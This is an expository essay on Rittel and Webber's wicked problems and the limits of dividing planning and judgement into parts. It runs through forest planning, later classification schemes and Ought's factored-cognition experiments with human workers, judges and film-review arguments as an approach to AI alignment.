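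Rittel called every constraint a decision, and mostly a decision of "resignation". In his example, a company carries prefabricated building parts on trucks, and the lowest underpass in its area limits how tall a part can be. If, say, the underpass is 4 metres high and the truck bed is 1 metre above the road, the analyst writes into the model that no part may exceed 3 metres. That limit then looks like a fact about the world, but the company could pay to raise the underpass or carry the tallest parts over it by helicopter.

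Planners have to accept most constraints, such as the height of an underpass, as fixed, and Rittel does not suggest otherwise. This becomes a problem when they delegate the work. A colleague who receives the finished model sees only the 3-metre limit and cannot tell whether somebody worked out the cost of a higher underpass or never thought of it.

### The wrong level

If a manager reports delays caused by inventory problems, she could reorganise the inventory, but Rittel points out that the delays may be a symptom of how the purchasing department is organised, or of the firm's personnel policy. Rittel and Webber hold that a wicked problem has no natural level at which to tackle it. The higher the level, the more general the problem becomes and the harder it is to do anything about it. At a low level the planner can act, but may only be treating a symptom. People inside an organisation tend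 to look for problems at too low a level. A police chief asked to name the problems of the police, they say, will probably ask for better hardware.

They use this to criticise incrementalism, the doctrine that government should proceed by small steps. Their example is an office that computerises an administrative process. The step succeeds in making the work cheaper and easier, but it also makes the existing organisation more expensive to change and gives new power to the people who control the information, who may resist later changes to their role. If the managers then decide that the whole office needs a different structure, they have to scrap the new system or build the reform around it, which makes the larger problem harder.

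This shows that small improvements can do harm, but not how often. Mending a broken street lamp, for example, does not make it harder to reform a town's government later. Rittel and Webber offer no way to recognise the harmful steps beforehand, and their statement that marginal improvement "does not guarantee overall improvement" is milder than the warning they draw from it. Still, a person who divides a task among others needs some guarantee that improving the parts will improve the whole, because none of the workers will be looking at the level above their own.

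### Nobody can declare the work finished

Rittel and Webber argue that a planner, unlike a chess player who has found the mating moves, cannot know that he has finished. He stops because he runs out of time, money or patience, or because he decides that the plan is good enough, though more work might always have produced a better one. In the lecture, Rittel argued that careful thought about consequences makes it harder to know when to stop, because every consequence has further consequences and the subject itself provides no stopping point. The further ahead the planner looks, the less certain he becomes, until the forecast no longer helps him to choose.

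The planner also cannot ask somebody to check the answer. Any competent chemist can test a proposed structural formula by agreed rules, but many people have an equal right to judge a freeway, and none of them can set the rules for the others. Even a standard that nearly everyone accepts may lose support. Rittel and Webber recall that Americans had once agreed almost unanimously on full employment, high productivity and a wide distribution of consumer goods. By 1973, manufacturing output had also come to mean dirty air and rivers, and some of the young had rejected consumption. A planner who had divided his work according to the old standard could have met every target and still faced angry crowds.

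Their account of policing shows how a result can fail to settle an argument. A city hires more officers because its officials believe this will reduce crime. Over the following years, arrests go up, while offences rise slightly more slowly than national income. Supporters of the policy point to the arrests or insist that crime would otherwise have risen faster. Opponents point out that crime rose. Rittel and Webber say that nobody can decisively test whether the extra officers reduce crime, which is too pessimistic about the factual question. A city that added officers in half its districts, chosen at random, could learn a good deal about their effect on burglary, but the experiment would not help residents agree on whether fewer burglaries were worth more street searches.

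A plan also goes on having effects for decades, and a late effect may outweigh all the early benefits, so the planner never sees the full result.

Rittel considered whether planners could break the judgement itself into parts. A planner who cannot say offhand whether a plan is good may judge its capital cost, maintenance cost and safety separately, and then combine the verdicts. If he is unsure about capital cost, he can divide that into construction, site and roofing. But at the end of every branch, somebody still has to judge offhand. If each judgement splits into three and each of those into three again, the planner has replaced one offhand judgement with nine, and he also has to decide how much weight each deserves. Rittel concluded that the more systematic people try to be, the more often they have to judge intuitively.

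Dividing the judgement can still help. A builder's guess about the cost of a roof is probably more reliable than anyone's guess about the merit of a whole plan, and two people who disagree about the plan may discover that they differ only about safety. But dividing the judgement does not turn it into a calculation. Rittel also thought that a computer might help people think of options but could not help them choose. Language models now rate options on request, but the residents along the route have no particular reason to accept a rating just because a machine produced it.

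### Freeways, subways and blame

A mathematician who fails to solve an equation loses little and can try again, but a city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. By the time the traffic proves disappointing, the city has spent the money and families have moved away. Rittel and Webber make the same point about public services, where pupils who go through an experimental curriculum carry its effects into adult life. Trying to undo the damage is a new planning problem with all the same difficulties. Planners can simulate the traffic first, but their choice of model determines which consequences they can trace, and Rittel observes that no model includes the effects of that choice.

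If a city cannot afford a trial of its own, it might treat another city's project as the trial. Rittel and Webber's seventh property challenges this. A city planning a subway may look like San Francisco, but its commuters may have different habits or live in different places, and that difference may matter more than all the similarities. Rittel and Webber say such an overriding difference might always exist. That possibility is a poor reason to ignore San Francisco, and they advise only against transferring its solutions directly. Even so, the property weakens the remedies Simon proposed for working part by part, because those depend on experience with similar jobs.

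The tenth property is that planners are liable for what their plans do to people. Scientists, by contrast, as the philosopher Karl Popper described them, put forward hypotheses so that others can try to refute them, and nobody blames a scientist whose hypothesis fails. This property differs in kind from the others because liability does not by itself make a problem hard to state, divide or test. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge is also liable, but has a clear test to meet. Liability matters to decomposition because dividing the work also tends to divide the responsibility. If five consultants each do their part well and the freeway still ruins a neighbourhood, each can truthfully say that his part was sound.

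### Carving off a piece

Churchman had seen this danger in his 1967 editorial, where he described two ways people try to tame a wicked problem. They create a general feeling of agreement, or they carve off a piece, find a rational solution to it and leave the rest to somebody else, presumably a manager. He thought the second method, typical of operations research, tames only the growl, so that the problem "no longer shows its teeth before it bites".

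Churchman concluded from this that it is morally wrong to attempt to tame only part of a wicked problem. He knew that management scientists would find this ridiculous, because their teachers had told them to tackle only feasible problems. He doubted that an analyst could avoid the wrong by telling the manager that he had dealt with one piece and that the rest was as dangerous as before. After months of expensive data collection and a large computer program, the manager would get the impression that most of the problem was under control, whatever the analyst said. Churchman ended by asking whether informing a manager means protecting oneself legally or trying to reach a shared understanding of what remains unsolved.

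Taken literally, Churchman's principle would mean that nearly all specialists act wrongly. Yet a surgeon who treats a pedestrian hit by a car does nothing wrong by leaving the road junction as it is. Rittel and Webber objected more narrowly, holding that it is wrong to treat a wicked problem as though it were tame, to tame it prematurely or to deny that it is wicked. Their view allows for taming part of a problem at the right time. Churchman's argument is most convincing where it concerns what the client comes to believe. A manager could easily mistake an optimal bus schedule for a transport policy, whereas nobody would think that mending the pedestrian's leg had made the junction safer. Whoever divides the work is in the best position to say what the parts leave out, and under Churchman's stricter reading, a sentence in the final report would not be enough to fulfil that duty.

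### The forests that keep needing plans

Foresters have long solved parts of problems without solving the whole. In *Complexity, Wickedness, and Public Forests* (1986), Allen and Gould argued that the people who ran America's national forests were confusing complexity with wickedness. A skyline logging system, which hauls timber on suspended cables, is complex, but an engineer with the right equations can work out the tension on each line. An analyst can likewise find the cheapest road network for a valley. That answer is useful only once somebody has decided that the valley should have roads, and that decision is wicked.

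In the Monongahela National Forest in West Virginia, foresters switched from felling selected trees to clearing whole stands, to restore hardwoods that earlier loggers had stripped of their best timber. The new growth came up on schedule, but the clearings damaged other things that people valued in the forest. The resulting dispute spread until it affected the legal position of forestry throughout the federal government, and by then people were fighting over who had a right to plan the forests at all. This case illustrates Rittel and Webber's warning about levels better than their own example of the computerised office, because the foresters had solved the smaller problem and the way they solved it caused the trouble.

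Congress passed the National Forest Management Act in 1976, and its regulations relied heavily on data, models and economic efficiency. Allen and Gould asked why the Forest Service still had to replan so often, and answered that planning has no stopping rule. A forest supervisor can test a plan only by seeing whether clients, officials and politicians will go along with it.

Events in the following decades gave them some support. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *History of Forest Planning*, the agency finished its last initial plan in 1995, two years after it had finished revising an earlier one. It also kept rewriting its planning rules, issuing versions in 1979, 1982, 2000, 2005, 2008 and 2012. A government review found the 2000 rule seriously flawed, and a federal court overturned the 2008 rule, so in 2009 forests could still use the 1982 procedures. By January 2023, the U.S. Forest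 Service's *Land Management Planning, Assessment, and Monitoring* listed 100 forests and grasslands whose plans needed revision or completion, including the Monongahela. Revisions were under way for 12 plans, and the agency expected to need another 15 to 20 years before every plan met the legal 15-year cycle.

Some of this would happen even if the problem weren't wicked. The law requires regular revision, trees grow and burn, and the agency warned that budgets, lawsuits and natural disasters could delay its schedule. Airlines also rewrite their timetables every season, and that doesn't make timetabling a wicked problem. The stronger evidence of wickedness is that people keep reopening the question of what the forests are for, which no calculation about cable tension or road costs could settle. Juneau Empire's *Tongass National Forest plan revision opens for public comment* (2026) reports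 that the Department of Agriculture began another revision for the Tongass, in Alaska, in February 2026. Its notice cited executive orders on timber and on Alaska's resources, and the department also gave tourism, subsistence and indigenous stewardship as reasons. In August, the department proposed a new rule on the 45 million acres of federal land that the Roadless Rule covers, according to ABC News' *Trump admin moves to allow logging and construction in national forests* (2026).

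Allen and Gould recommended incremental planning, in which managers correct the faults of the present plan as people notice them, while the faults are still small. They observed that a national review of roadless land had failed while wilderness laws for single states were succeeding. Rittel and Webber warned against incremental planning, and the Monongahela clearings are an awkward precedent for it. The two pairs of writers were worried about different requirements. A small step is easier to retry and to agree on, which helps when planners have little room for trial and error, but its size does nothing to ensure that it will still make sense once someone takes up the larger question.

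### Dividing the debate

Rittel proposed a "second generation" of methods that treat planning as an argument among the people whom the plan will affect, rather than concluding that planners should give up or trust their instincts. He thought that these people usually know most about the problem, and that nobody's degree or rank makes his judgement of the plan superior. His other reason was that each step towards a plan rests on some view of what ought to happen, and nobody can recover those views from the finished plan. A client who lets someone else plan for him therefore loses control of the result unless the planner explains his judgements along the way.

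Werner Kunz and Rittel designed the issue-based information system, or IBIS, to record such an argument. Their abstract, on CogNexus Institute's *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems*, lists the system's elements as topics, issues, questions of fact, positions, arguments and model problems. Government agencies were already testing three manual versions, and a computer version was in preparation. Noble and Rittel's *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (1988) describes a computer version written in the programming language C. In their account, each issue has several alternative positions, and each argument supports or opposes a position or another argument. Participants treat new issues that come up during the discussion in the same way.

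Rittel's lecture includes a case that shows how this could work. A company is choosing among three possible sites for a plant. The issue is the location, and each site is a position. Suppose one manager argues for the second site because it is near a railway, and another objects that the ground there is soft. Whether the ground will bear the plant is a question of fact, so the company can ask an engineer. Once the managers have chosen a site, they face the new issue of whether the building should have one storey or two. If two storeys turn out to be too heavy for the ground, they can return to the choice of site and find their earlier reasons on record. Someone may also object that they should first ask whether to build a plant at all. Noble and Rittel count room for such objections as an advantage of the method, because it makes somebody more likely to attack the problem at a higher level.

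The system divides the debate into small units that different people can work on. One person may collect arguments for a site while another looks for objections, and neither has to understand the whole plan. But these units are not subproblems in the sense that decomposition requires. When the engineer reports on the ground, he settles one fact but does not make part of the decision about the site. The system has no rule for combining ten arguments into a decision the way the manager of the clerks combined ten subtotals, because one strong objection may outweigh the other nine. The participants have to read the arguments together and judge. They can also reopen any issue, so nobody has to promise that an answer will not change.

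The method needs neither a full problem statement in advance nor parts that stay solved. It helps less with the other two requirements. Rittel expected it to help people forget less, raise better questions and understand why others disagreed with them, but he warned that more deliberation does not lead to agreement. To deal with the risk of failure, he suggested that planners find accomplices willing to share it. The company's managers could record many arguments about three sites and still stop only when the money for the study ran out. Once they had built the plant, they could not try the other two sites.

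## The view that wickedness is a matter of degree

A company choosing among three sites for a plant has an easier job than a government trying to end poverty, even though neither can prove that its debate is finished. Rittel and Webber used only two words, "wicked" and "tame", for the whole range. The word "wicked" still caught on. Lönngren and van Poeck (2020), in *Wicked problems*, searched a large research database and found fewer than ten papers a year on "wicked problems" between 1973 and 2001, but more than 200 in 2017. By then several scholars of public policy doubted, for different reasons, some better than others, that such problems form a distinct kind.

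### Objections to a separate category

Rittel and Webber placed tame problems in science and engineering and wicked ones in social policy. Lönngren and van Poeck report that Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the concept partly because it treats nature and society as fundamentally different subjects. Ribeiro traces the division to the philosophers of science Karl Popper, who tried to separate science from metaphysics, and Thomas Kuhn, who compared research to solving puzzles. Rittel and Webber's example of a chemist fits Kuhn's comparison.

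Robert Farrell and Cliff Hooker argued in 2013 that limited resources, complexity and disputed norms explain the properties on Rittel and Webber's list, and that scientists face all three. For instance, biologists who want to know why a fishery collapsed can afford only a few seasons of sampling. The fish interact with dozens of other species, and the biologists may disagree about how much evidence would justify closing the fishery.

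A dispute can also look like a problem in physics. Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* describes Florida canals where the water is rising. An analyst can write an equation that relates the water's height to the number of spillways and the level in the holding pools. But the equation leaves out the residents' disagreements about how fast the sea is rising, how pure the stored water must be before people drink it, and whether to pay for spillways at all.

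These examples show that Rittel and Webber drew their line in the wrong place, but there could still be a line elsewhere. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* defends the concept and keeps wicked and tame as different types of difficulty, but concedes that a problem's type does not depend simply on whether it is scientific or social.

Another objection is that few real problems have all ten properties, and Rittel and Webber gave no rule for how many a problem needs. If it needs all ten, even a new subway may not qualify, because the city can count the passengers. If one is enough, a parish council choosing a colour for its bus shelter has a wicked problem, since no colour is true or false. There is also no test for wickedness that could settle unclear cases, as there is for measles. A doctor can recognise measles in a patient who lacks one of the usual symptoms,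 and can test for the virus when the symptoms are unclear.

Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, are more concerned with how the label affects policy. They think writers tend to treat wicked problems as one tangled mass, which leaves officials with no obvious place to start. According to a summary by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, also titled *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021), they also object to counting a policy as a failure unless it transforms the problem. They would rather ask whether a policy improves matters or helps people manage them. Smoking supports their view, since taxes, limits on advertising and warnings on packets can each save lives even if people never stop smoking altogether.

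This is a better criticism of how people use the word "wicked" than of Rittel and Webber, who did not tell planners to give up. Lönngren and van Poeck note the related complaint that officials can call a problem wicked to excuse their failure to deal with it.

### Two questions and four classes

Several critics have replaced the two categories with a scheme that sorts problems by how well people understand them and how far people agree about what they want. Hoppe and Turnbull, who had earlier rejected the concept of wicked problems, use these criteria to define four types of problem in their workshop paper *The politicality of problem structuring*. In *Position*, Pérez-Ortiz (2026), a computer scientist at University College London, adapts an earlier version of this scheme to machine learning. She wants researchers to classify a problem before they choose a method. ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness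 in policy problems* (2026) summarises a similar scheme that Lazo, Kerstens and Greco proposed in June 2026.

| Understanding | Agreement | Hoppe and Turnbull | Pérez-Ortiz | Lazo and colleagues, in ANZSOG's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | High | Structured | Tame | Tame complexity |
| Good | Low | Moderately structured, with ambivalence | Value-contested | Social dilemma |
| Poor | High | Moderately structured, with uncertainty | Knowledge-deficient | Complex analytical problem |
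| Poor | Low | Unstructured | Fully wicked | Complex societal problem |

The schemes match less closely than they appear to in the table, because Lazo and colleagues measure the complexity of the system, not what people know about it. Their example of a complex analytical problem is dividing a hospital's resources among COVID-19 patients. A hospital has many interacting parts, but analysts may understand them well enough to build a useful model. Pérez-Ortiz's example in the same row is the recovery of a coral reef, where the scientists lack the knowledge to build one.

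Alford and Head have a finer scheme with nine cells. They classify problems by whether officials know both the problem and its solution, only the problem, or neither. They classify the people involved by whether they share knowledge and interests, have scattered knowledge but broadly agree, or are divided in both respects. Roberts (2018), in *Wicked Problem Territory and the Design Strategy*, objects that this treats cooperation, knowledge and conflict as a single quantity. Her objection is sound, because the scheme has no column for people who share knowledge but have opposed interests. For example, two brothers who inherit a farm may both know what it is worth, while one wants to sell and the other wants to stay.

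Agreement is also hard to measure from outside. Hoppe and Turnbull warn that people in power can impose their own definition of a problem and suppress the questions others would raise. An official who finds little conflict over a new road may not have heard from anyone who lives beside it.

### What can still be divided

Pérez-Ortiz's example of a tame problem is turning the turbines of a wind farm to maximise their total electricity output. Each turbine slows the wind for any turbine behind it. Suppose that two turbines facing straight into the wind produce 100 and 60 units. If the front one turns slightly aside, its output may fall to 95 while the rear one's rises to 75, which raises the total from 160 to 170. Two workers who each maximised one turbine's output would miss this gain, but a program that handles both turbines can find it, and the engineers can confirm it with a meter. If the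 new setting disappoints them, they can turn the turbines back.

The people involved with a damaged coral reef may all want the corals to recover but not know how they will respond to unprecedented conditions. They can still divide the work into trials. Because they agree on what recovery means, separate teams could plant different species on different stretches of reef and compare the results. Their findings remain provisional, since a coral that survives for ten years may die in the eleventh. For problems like this, Pérez-Ortiz wants researchers to test their models against several possible futures instead of tuning them to the most likely one.

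Conservation can also divide people over aims. Pérez-Ortiz warns that a system may perform better on its assigned task while losing the support of people who live off the land. In a project against poaching, one group can train a program to detect poachers in images while another plans the rangers' patrols, but neither can decide how much intrusion the villagers should have to accept. Suppose plan A would save 80 animals a year with 60 searches of homes, plan B 70 with 20, and plan C 65 with 30. The specialists can discard C, because B saves more animals with fewer searches. A and B form what economists call a Pareto frontier, a set of plans where doing better on one measure means doing worse on another. The villagers, rangers and conservationists still have to choose between them.

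Pérez-Ortiz's analysis of anti-poaching shows how much a problem's class depends on what the analyst includes. She points out that poachers may respond to better detection by moving elsewhere or becoming more violent, and that visible successes may draw money away from community schemes. An analyst who studies only the cameras and patrol routes might see a dispute about aims, but one who includes these effects will also find causes that nobody understands well, which makes the problem fully wicked.

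Her main example of a fully wicked problem is precision agriculture, in which AI helps farmers to manage fertiliser, water and pests. An engineer can still build a program that recognises weeds, and a farmer can measure how much herbicide it saves. These results do not show whether the technology is good overall, because it may also help large farms to displace small ones, and agribusiness and smallholders judge that outcome differently. Pérez-Ortiz wants developers to decide before they introduce a system what would make them change or withdraw it, and to keep watching what happens around it afterwards.

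Self-driving cars show how a part can improve while the whole gets worse. Pérez-Ortiz cites an estimate that automation reduces a car's operating emissions by 21% on average, and other estimates that households will drive between 2% and 47% more. If the reduction applies to every mile, total emissions fall by about 19% at the low estimate of extra driving (0.79 × 1.02 = 0.81) and rise by about 16% at the high one (0.79 × 1.47 = 1.16). Tests of the car alone would show the same 21% reduction in both cases.

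Pérez-Ortiz predicts that in wicked domains, AI systems built for efficiency or other narrow aims are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it, and she calls this claim falsifiable. Researchers could check whether driving increases, but to test the general claim they would need a measure of instability that the parties accept, and she says people in such domains often lack an agreed measure of success.

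### Whether the difficulties add up

Some defenders of the original idea think the newer schemes lose too much of it. In *Untangling Wicked Problems*, McCall and Burge complain that several reinterpretations contradict both one another and what Rittel and Webber wrote. The Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* rejects proposals to condense the ten properties into four or five, arguing that each property records a particular frustration Rittel and Webber had met in planning.

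A defender could also argue that the difficulties make one another worse, so scoring them separately underestimates how hard the problem is. Suppose that a district tries precision farming for five years to find out how it affects small farms. The parties would dispute what the result meant, and by the end some of the smallholders who objected might have sold their land. A trial on the reef would help everyone there to learn, because they agree about the goal. Pérez-Ortiz's analysis gives this argument some support, since she attributes both the lack of a safe way to learn by trial and the lack of an agreed measure of success to uncertainty and disagreement acting together.

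This is a good reason not to rate a problem by adding two scores, but it does not make wicked problems a separate kind. Two medicines that are harmless alone may be dangerous together, but a doctor can still tell a mild reaction from a severe one.

### Disagreement and capacity

Simon also refused to draw a boundary, but he did so because of the solver's limited capacity. Turnbull and Hoppe attribute the difficulty mainly to the political distance between the people inquiring into a problem. If the undecided family hired an architect with a better memory, Simon would expect fewer of their requirements to come up late, but the grandmother and the parents would still want different things. If the family agreed instead, the political distance would disappear, but the architect would still have to remember requirements such as the heating.

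Hoppe and Turnbull treat Simon as an early ally. They equate his ill-structured problems with wicked ones, which blurs the difference between the two, because the architect in Simon's example has no opponents. They also credit him with the view that a well-structured problem can have a fail-safe solution, but he never promised that anyone would finish solving one.

Turnbull and Hoppe go further in their 2018 paper, claiming that a problem remains highly problematic only when the parties explicitly keep a wide political distance from each other. The reef is a counterexample, since people can agree completely about what they want and still have no idea how to get it. Their later scheme handles such cases better because it rates knowledge separately from agreement.

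### A planner with unlimited memory

A planner who remembered everything anyone has recorded and could carry out any computation instantly would have much less trouble with some of Rittel and Webber's difficulties. Dunn retells a fable by the systems theorist Russell Ackoff about an office building where tenants complain of long waits for the lifts. Engineers propose more lifts, faster lifts or computer control, and the manager finds all three too expensive. A young assistant then suggests putting mirrors in the lobbies, and the waits seem shorter because people are no longer bored.

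The unlimited planner would have considered mirrors from the start. She would also have asked about the strength of the ceiling before entering Rittel's locked room, because she could work through every plan she could describe before choosing one. She would never stop just because she had run out of time, or forget how a change in one part affected another.

Prediction and explanation would improve less, since memory and computation cannot supply facts that nobody has observed. If several theories fit the records on corals equally well, the planner could not infer from those records how corals will behave in conditions they do not cover. Two explanations of poverty might also fit all the available data. To choose between them, she might need a new trial, and its effects on the people involved would be as lasting as before. She also could not be sure that a subway that worked in one city would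 work in another if nobody had recorded the difference that mattered.

People would still disagree even if the planner could predict every consequence. A mirror does not help a tenant who keeps missing meetings, and she cannot show by further computation that his complaint matters less than the cost of another lift. She would also still be responsible for the harm her plan did. Without an agreed ranking of plans, she could compare them all and still have no best plan to stop at.

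The planner might try to settle the matter by calculating how everyone would vote. Suppose three residents rank a freeway, a railway and no construction. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers the railway, then no construction, then the freeway, while the third prefers no construction, then the freeway, then the railway. Two of the three prefer the freeway to the railway, two prefer the railway to no construction, and two prefer no construction to the freeway. Whichever option she chose, a majority would prefer another. Even if she knew exactly what each resident wanted, she would still need a rule for choosing an option, and the residents could dispute that rule too.

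## Factored cognition and the hope of revising the breakdown along the way

Factored cognition rests on the hope that a very large number of ordinary workers might together do much of what a planner with unlimited memory could do. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sat on its board, described how such workers could take on a question that nobody knows at the start how to divide.

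### Asking how to ask

In Stuhlmüller's 2018 version, a worker has perhaps 15 minutes to spend on a question. She can answer it herself or ask a subquestion, which goes to a different worker with the same choice. Apart from her question and the answers to her subquestions, she sees nothing of what the other workers are doing. Each question has a budget of work, which she divides among her subquestions. If the material is too long to write out, such as a novel, she sends a pointer that the next worker can open.

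A worker who doesn't know how to divide a question can first ask a subquestion about what approach to take, then ask somebody to carry out the approach that comes back. Whoever receives that first subquestion can in turn ask how best to look for an approach. Stuhlmüller considered this kind of question in some ways the most important, because workers with a larger budget might find an approach quite different from the first one that came to mind.

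Nobody therefore needs a full plan at the start. The worker asks one question, reads the answer and decides what to ask next. If the answer shows that her question was poor, she drops it. People already think this way when they are alone. Someone buying a present starts by asking what her friend enjoys, then realises that the friend knows far more about her hobby than any giver could. She looks instead for something the friend would like but knows little about.

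Stuhlmüller also pointed out that enough workers could run any computer program this way, since each can carry out a simple step such as adding two numbers. If they fail at a problem, it is because they could not find the right program through short pieces of work. This defence is weaker than it sounds. The man in Rittel's locked room could easily have checked the ceiling, but nobody knew to ask about it.

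The number of workers grows quickly with depth. If every worker asks two subquestions, a tree with ten levels below the first worker requires 2,046 more people (2 + 4 + … + 1,024). Christiano proposed training an AI system to imitate a small tree of workers, building the next tree from copies of that system, and repeating the process. After several rounds, a tree of three could approximate one too large for any employer to staff. Stuhlmüller warned that this training would need much better machine learning than existed in 2018.

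### Two levels below the surgery

Ought divides the choice between laser eye surgery and glasses into three questions: which factors the asker should consider, how the two options compare on those factors, and what she should decide given the comparison. A layperson cannot judge even the first directly, because she cannot tell which of two experts' lists of factors is better. The worker on that question breaks it down further, into the question about Reddit posts and a similar one about the most recent clinical trial, and uses the two answers to choose between the lists.

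In Ought's example the two options stay fixed. Suppose we extend it so that the worker also asks why the asker wants to stop wearing glasses, and she replies that she is happy with them the rest of the week, but they steam up when she plays hockey on Saturdays. Both experts have answered the wrong question, because she needs something to wear for two hours a week, and the choice between surgery and glasses left out contact lenses and goggles. The worker at the top can abandon the comparison and ask which of these is suitable for hockey. Only the few minutes spent reading the clinical trial are wasted.

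A good optician might have asked about hockey at the outset. With subquestions, the first worker did not have to think of it. But the worker who heard about the hockey had instructions to list factors, and may just add "sport" to the list. The worker above then reads "appearance, cost, risk, sport" and goes on comparing surgery with glasses. An answer can change the original question only if it reaches someone who can act on it and who knows enough about that question to see that it should change.

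### What each worker can notice

Simon's machine also revises its problem as it goes, but it keeps all its current goals and constraints in one place, whereas a factored worker considers only her own question. (This comparison is the report's own.) If two branches contradict each other, nobody can notice until both answers reach the same worker.

Even she may miss it. Suppose one worker looks for the cheapest clinic, finds it 300 miles away and reports a price of £1,500. Another estimates the time off work, assumes a clinic in town and reports two half-days. The worker above them receives a price and a number of days, each correct for some clinic, and cannot tell that no clinic offers both. Simon's machine could at least have held the distant address and the short absence together in one memory.

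They might still have gone unnoticed, as the architect's enlarged windows did after he had chosen the furnace. Factored workers have an advantage over the architect because they write everything down, so somebody can compare two branches. But ten branches make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and the comparison helps only if the checker knows which assumptions to look for.

One critic of the scheme thinks its main problem is that a worker can alternate between asking and answering only a few times. Someone who thinks about a problem for decades does this millions of times, and each answer improves the next question. In the critic's rough model, every answer increases understanding by a fixed proportion *c*, so *t* answers multiply it by (1 + *c*)^*t*. If *c* is 0.1, ten answers multiply understanding by about 2.6, and a hundred by nearly 14,000. A worker with one hour gets better answers,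 since a whole team may work on each, but far fewer of them. The critic also doubts that the worker can compensate by asking others how to divide the question, because they lack the understanding needed to ask good questions. No data support the model, and the critic concedes that real progress comes in jumps. The underlying point is still sound where people learn what to ask only by working on the answer.

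### Ten minutes each

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematics problems in relay in the autumn of 2018. Each player spent ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed both to someone who had not seen the work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. One was to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

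The players started 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain had 41 people, and it probably failed because of one wrong line of code that was still there at the end. To find the line, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made good progress when an earlier player had left a separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that required no understanding of the rest.

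These problems were tame, and every player could read everything earlier players had left. In both respects the relay was easier than factored cognition is meant to be, so the result is discouraging, though it is weak evidence. The players spent 48 hours in all, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is no more than one person might have needed alone. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with solo work and concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay. Goldhaber said afterwards that he couldn't tell whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software.

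The successes are hard to interpret too. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, predicted before anyone played that a fifth player might ignore the first four and work out the answer alone. John Wentworth, who later became a prominent critic of the approach, heard from a participant that something like this had happened. If so, some of the four solutions were the work of one fast programmer and aren't evidence that dividing the work succeeded.

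### Film reviews and the weakest step

Ought moved on to questions about texts that the judge had not read. Stuhlmüller demonstrated the method in 2019 with Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp. One expert had read an article about the plan and was told to answer honestly, while another was told to trick the judge. The judge had to decide whether the ship could have worked and asked for the best argument on one side. Further judges then asked how strong that argument was. The last judge only had to choose between two quotations about television presenters who had built a small boat from the material. According to one quotation, the presenters doubted that the material would work for an aircraft carrier, which settled that part of the dispute.

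The judges in this demonstration thought of their subquestions as they went along, as the hope of revision requires. Stuhlmüller expected to have fairly conclusive evidence, for limited sets of questions, within about a year. The experiment that Ought reported in January 2020, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, had a more rigid design. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then argued for the claim through several subclaims, each supported by short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

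Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 other true claims. A step passed only if practically every judge gave it more than a 23% chance of being right, a pass mark Ought chose after seeing the data. Under another reasonable rule, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, not much better than accepting all 49. The judges disagreed so widely about single steps that the result depended on how Ought combined their estimates. Ought also could not show that two levels worked better than one.

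In one mistake, the judges accepted a false claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread despite the ban. Together they sounded convincing, but the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap between the subclaims and the conclusion, and the opposing expert could not explain it because the rules allowed only quotations.

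Some true claims failed because the evidence for them could not be split into parts. One reviewer described a film by listing small humiliations in its heroine's life, such as a stranger in a bar spoiling the plot of the novel she is reading. The paragraph as a whole conveys admiration for the film, but no single sentence does. Under the pass mark it used to study errors, Ought attributed half of the 12 wrongly rejected claims partly to such indirect or ambiguous evidence. It hoped that larger trees would help.

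According to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Ought wanted to learn whether several approaches to AI alignment were viable, although the experiment involved no machine learning. It tested only part of what those approaches need. The experts had read the whole review before they divided the argument, and they chose claims that suited a two-level argument. The judges only had to check a finished breakdown, not find or change one.

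In 2018, Stuhlmüller had suggested a harder test, in which workers would attempt an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook they had not read. An ordinary reader reaches such an exercise after solving many easier ones. Workers with 15 minutes each would have to replace that slow learning with written notes. The critic who proposed the model of growing understanding thought there was an 85% chance that Ought would not manage this with people who had half an hour each. A more sympathetic commentator later said that small groups could not be expected to solve hard textbook exercises without additional tricks, and that Ought had probably never expected them to. Ought had talked from early on about much larger trees, stored answers and automated ways of dividing questions.

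If that is right, a small group's failure is weak evidence about what a huge tree could do. Experiments with people could then hardly have refuted the idea, since nobody could hire enough of them. Experiments with AI agents would have a better chance of refuting it.

### One part that nobody can divide

Wentworth thought there was plenty of evidence already. He called his August 2022 LessWrong post *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* a rant because he meant it to be one-sided, and he said his considered opinions were usually kinder. He accepted that many problems divide well, as production lines show. But people who hope to make AI safe by dividing every hard question will meet a great many subproblems, and the approach fails if they can't divide even one of them without missing something crucial. If 200 subproblems each have an independent 99% chance of dividing well, the chance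 that all of them do is about 13%.

A subproblem that one worker can finish in 15 minutes does not need to be divided. Workers who get stuck can look for a different breakdown that avoids the difficult part, as the asker avoided the question of surgery once she had mentioned hockey. Wentworth's objection still applies when every breakdown contains the same large, indivisible part, or when the workers don't realise that they have missed something, as the judges of the claim about China did not.

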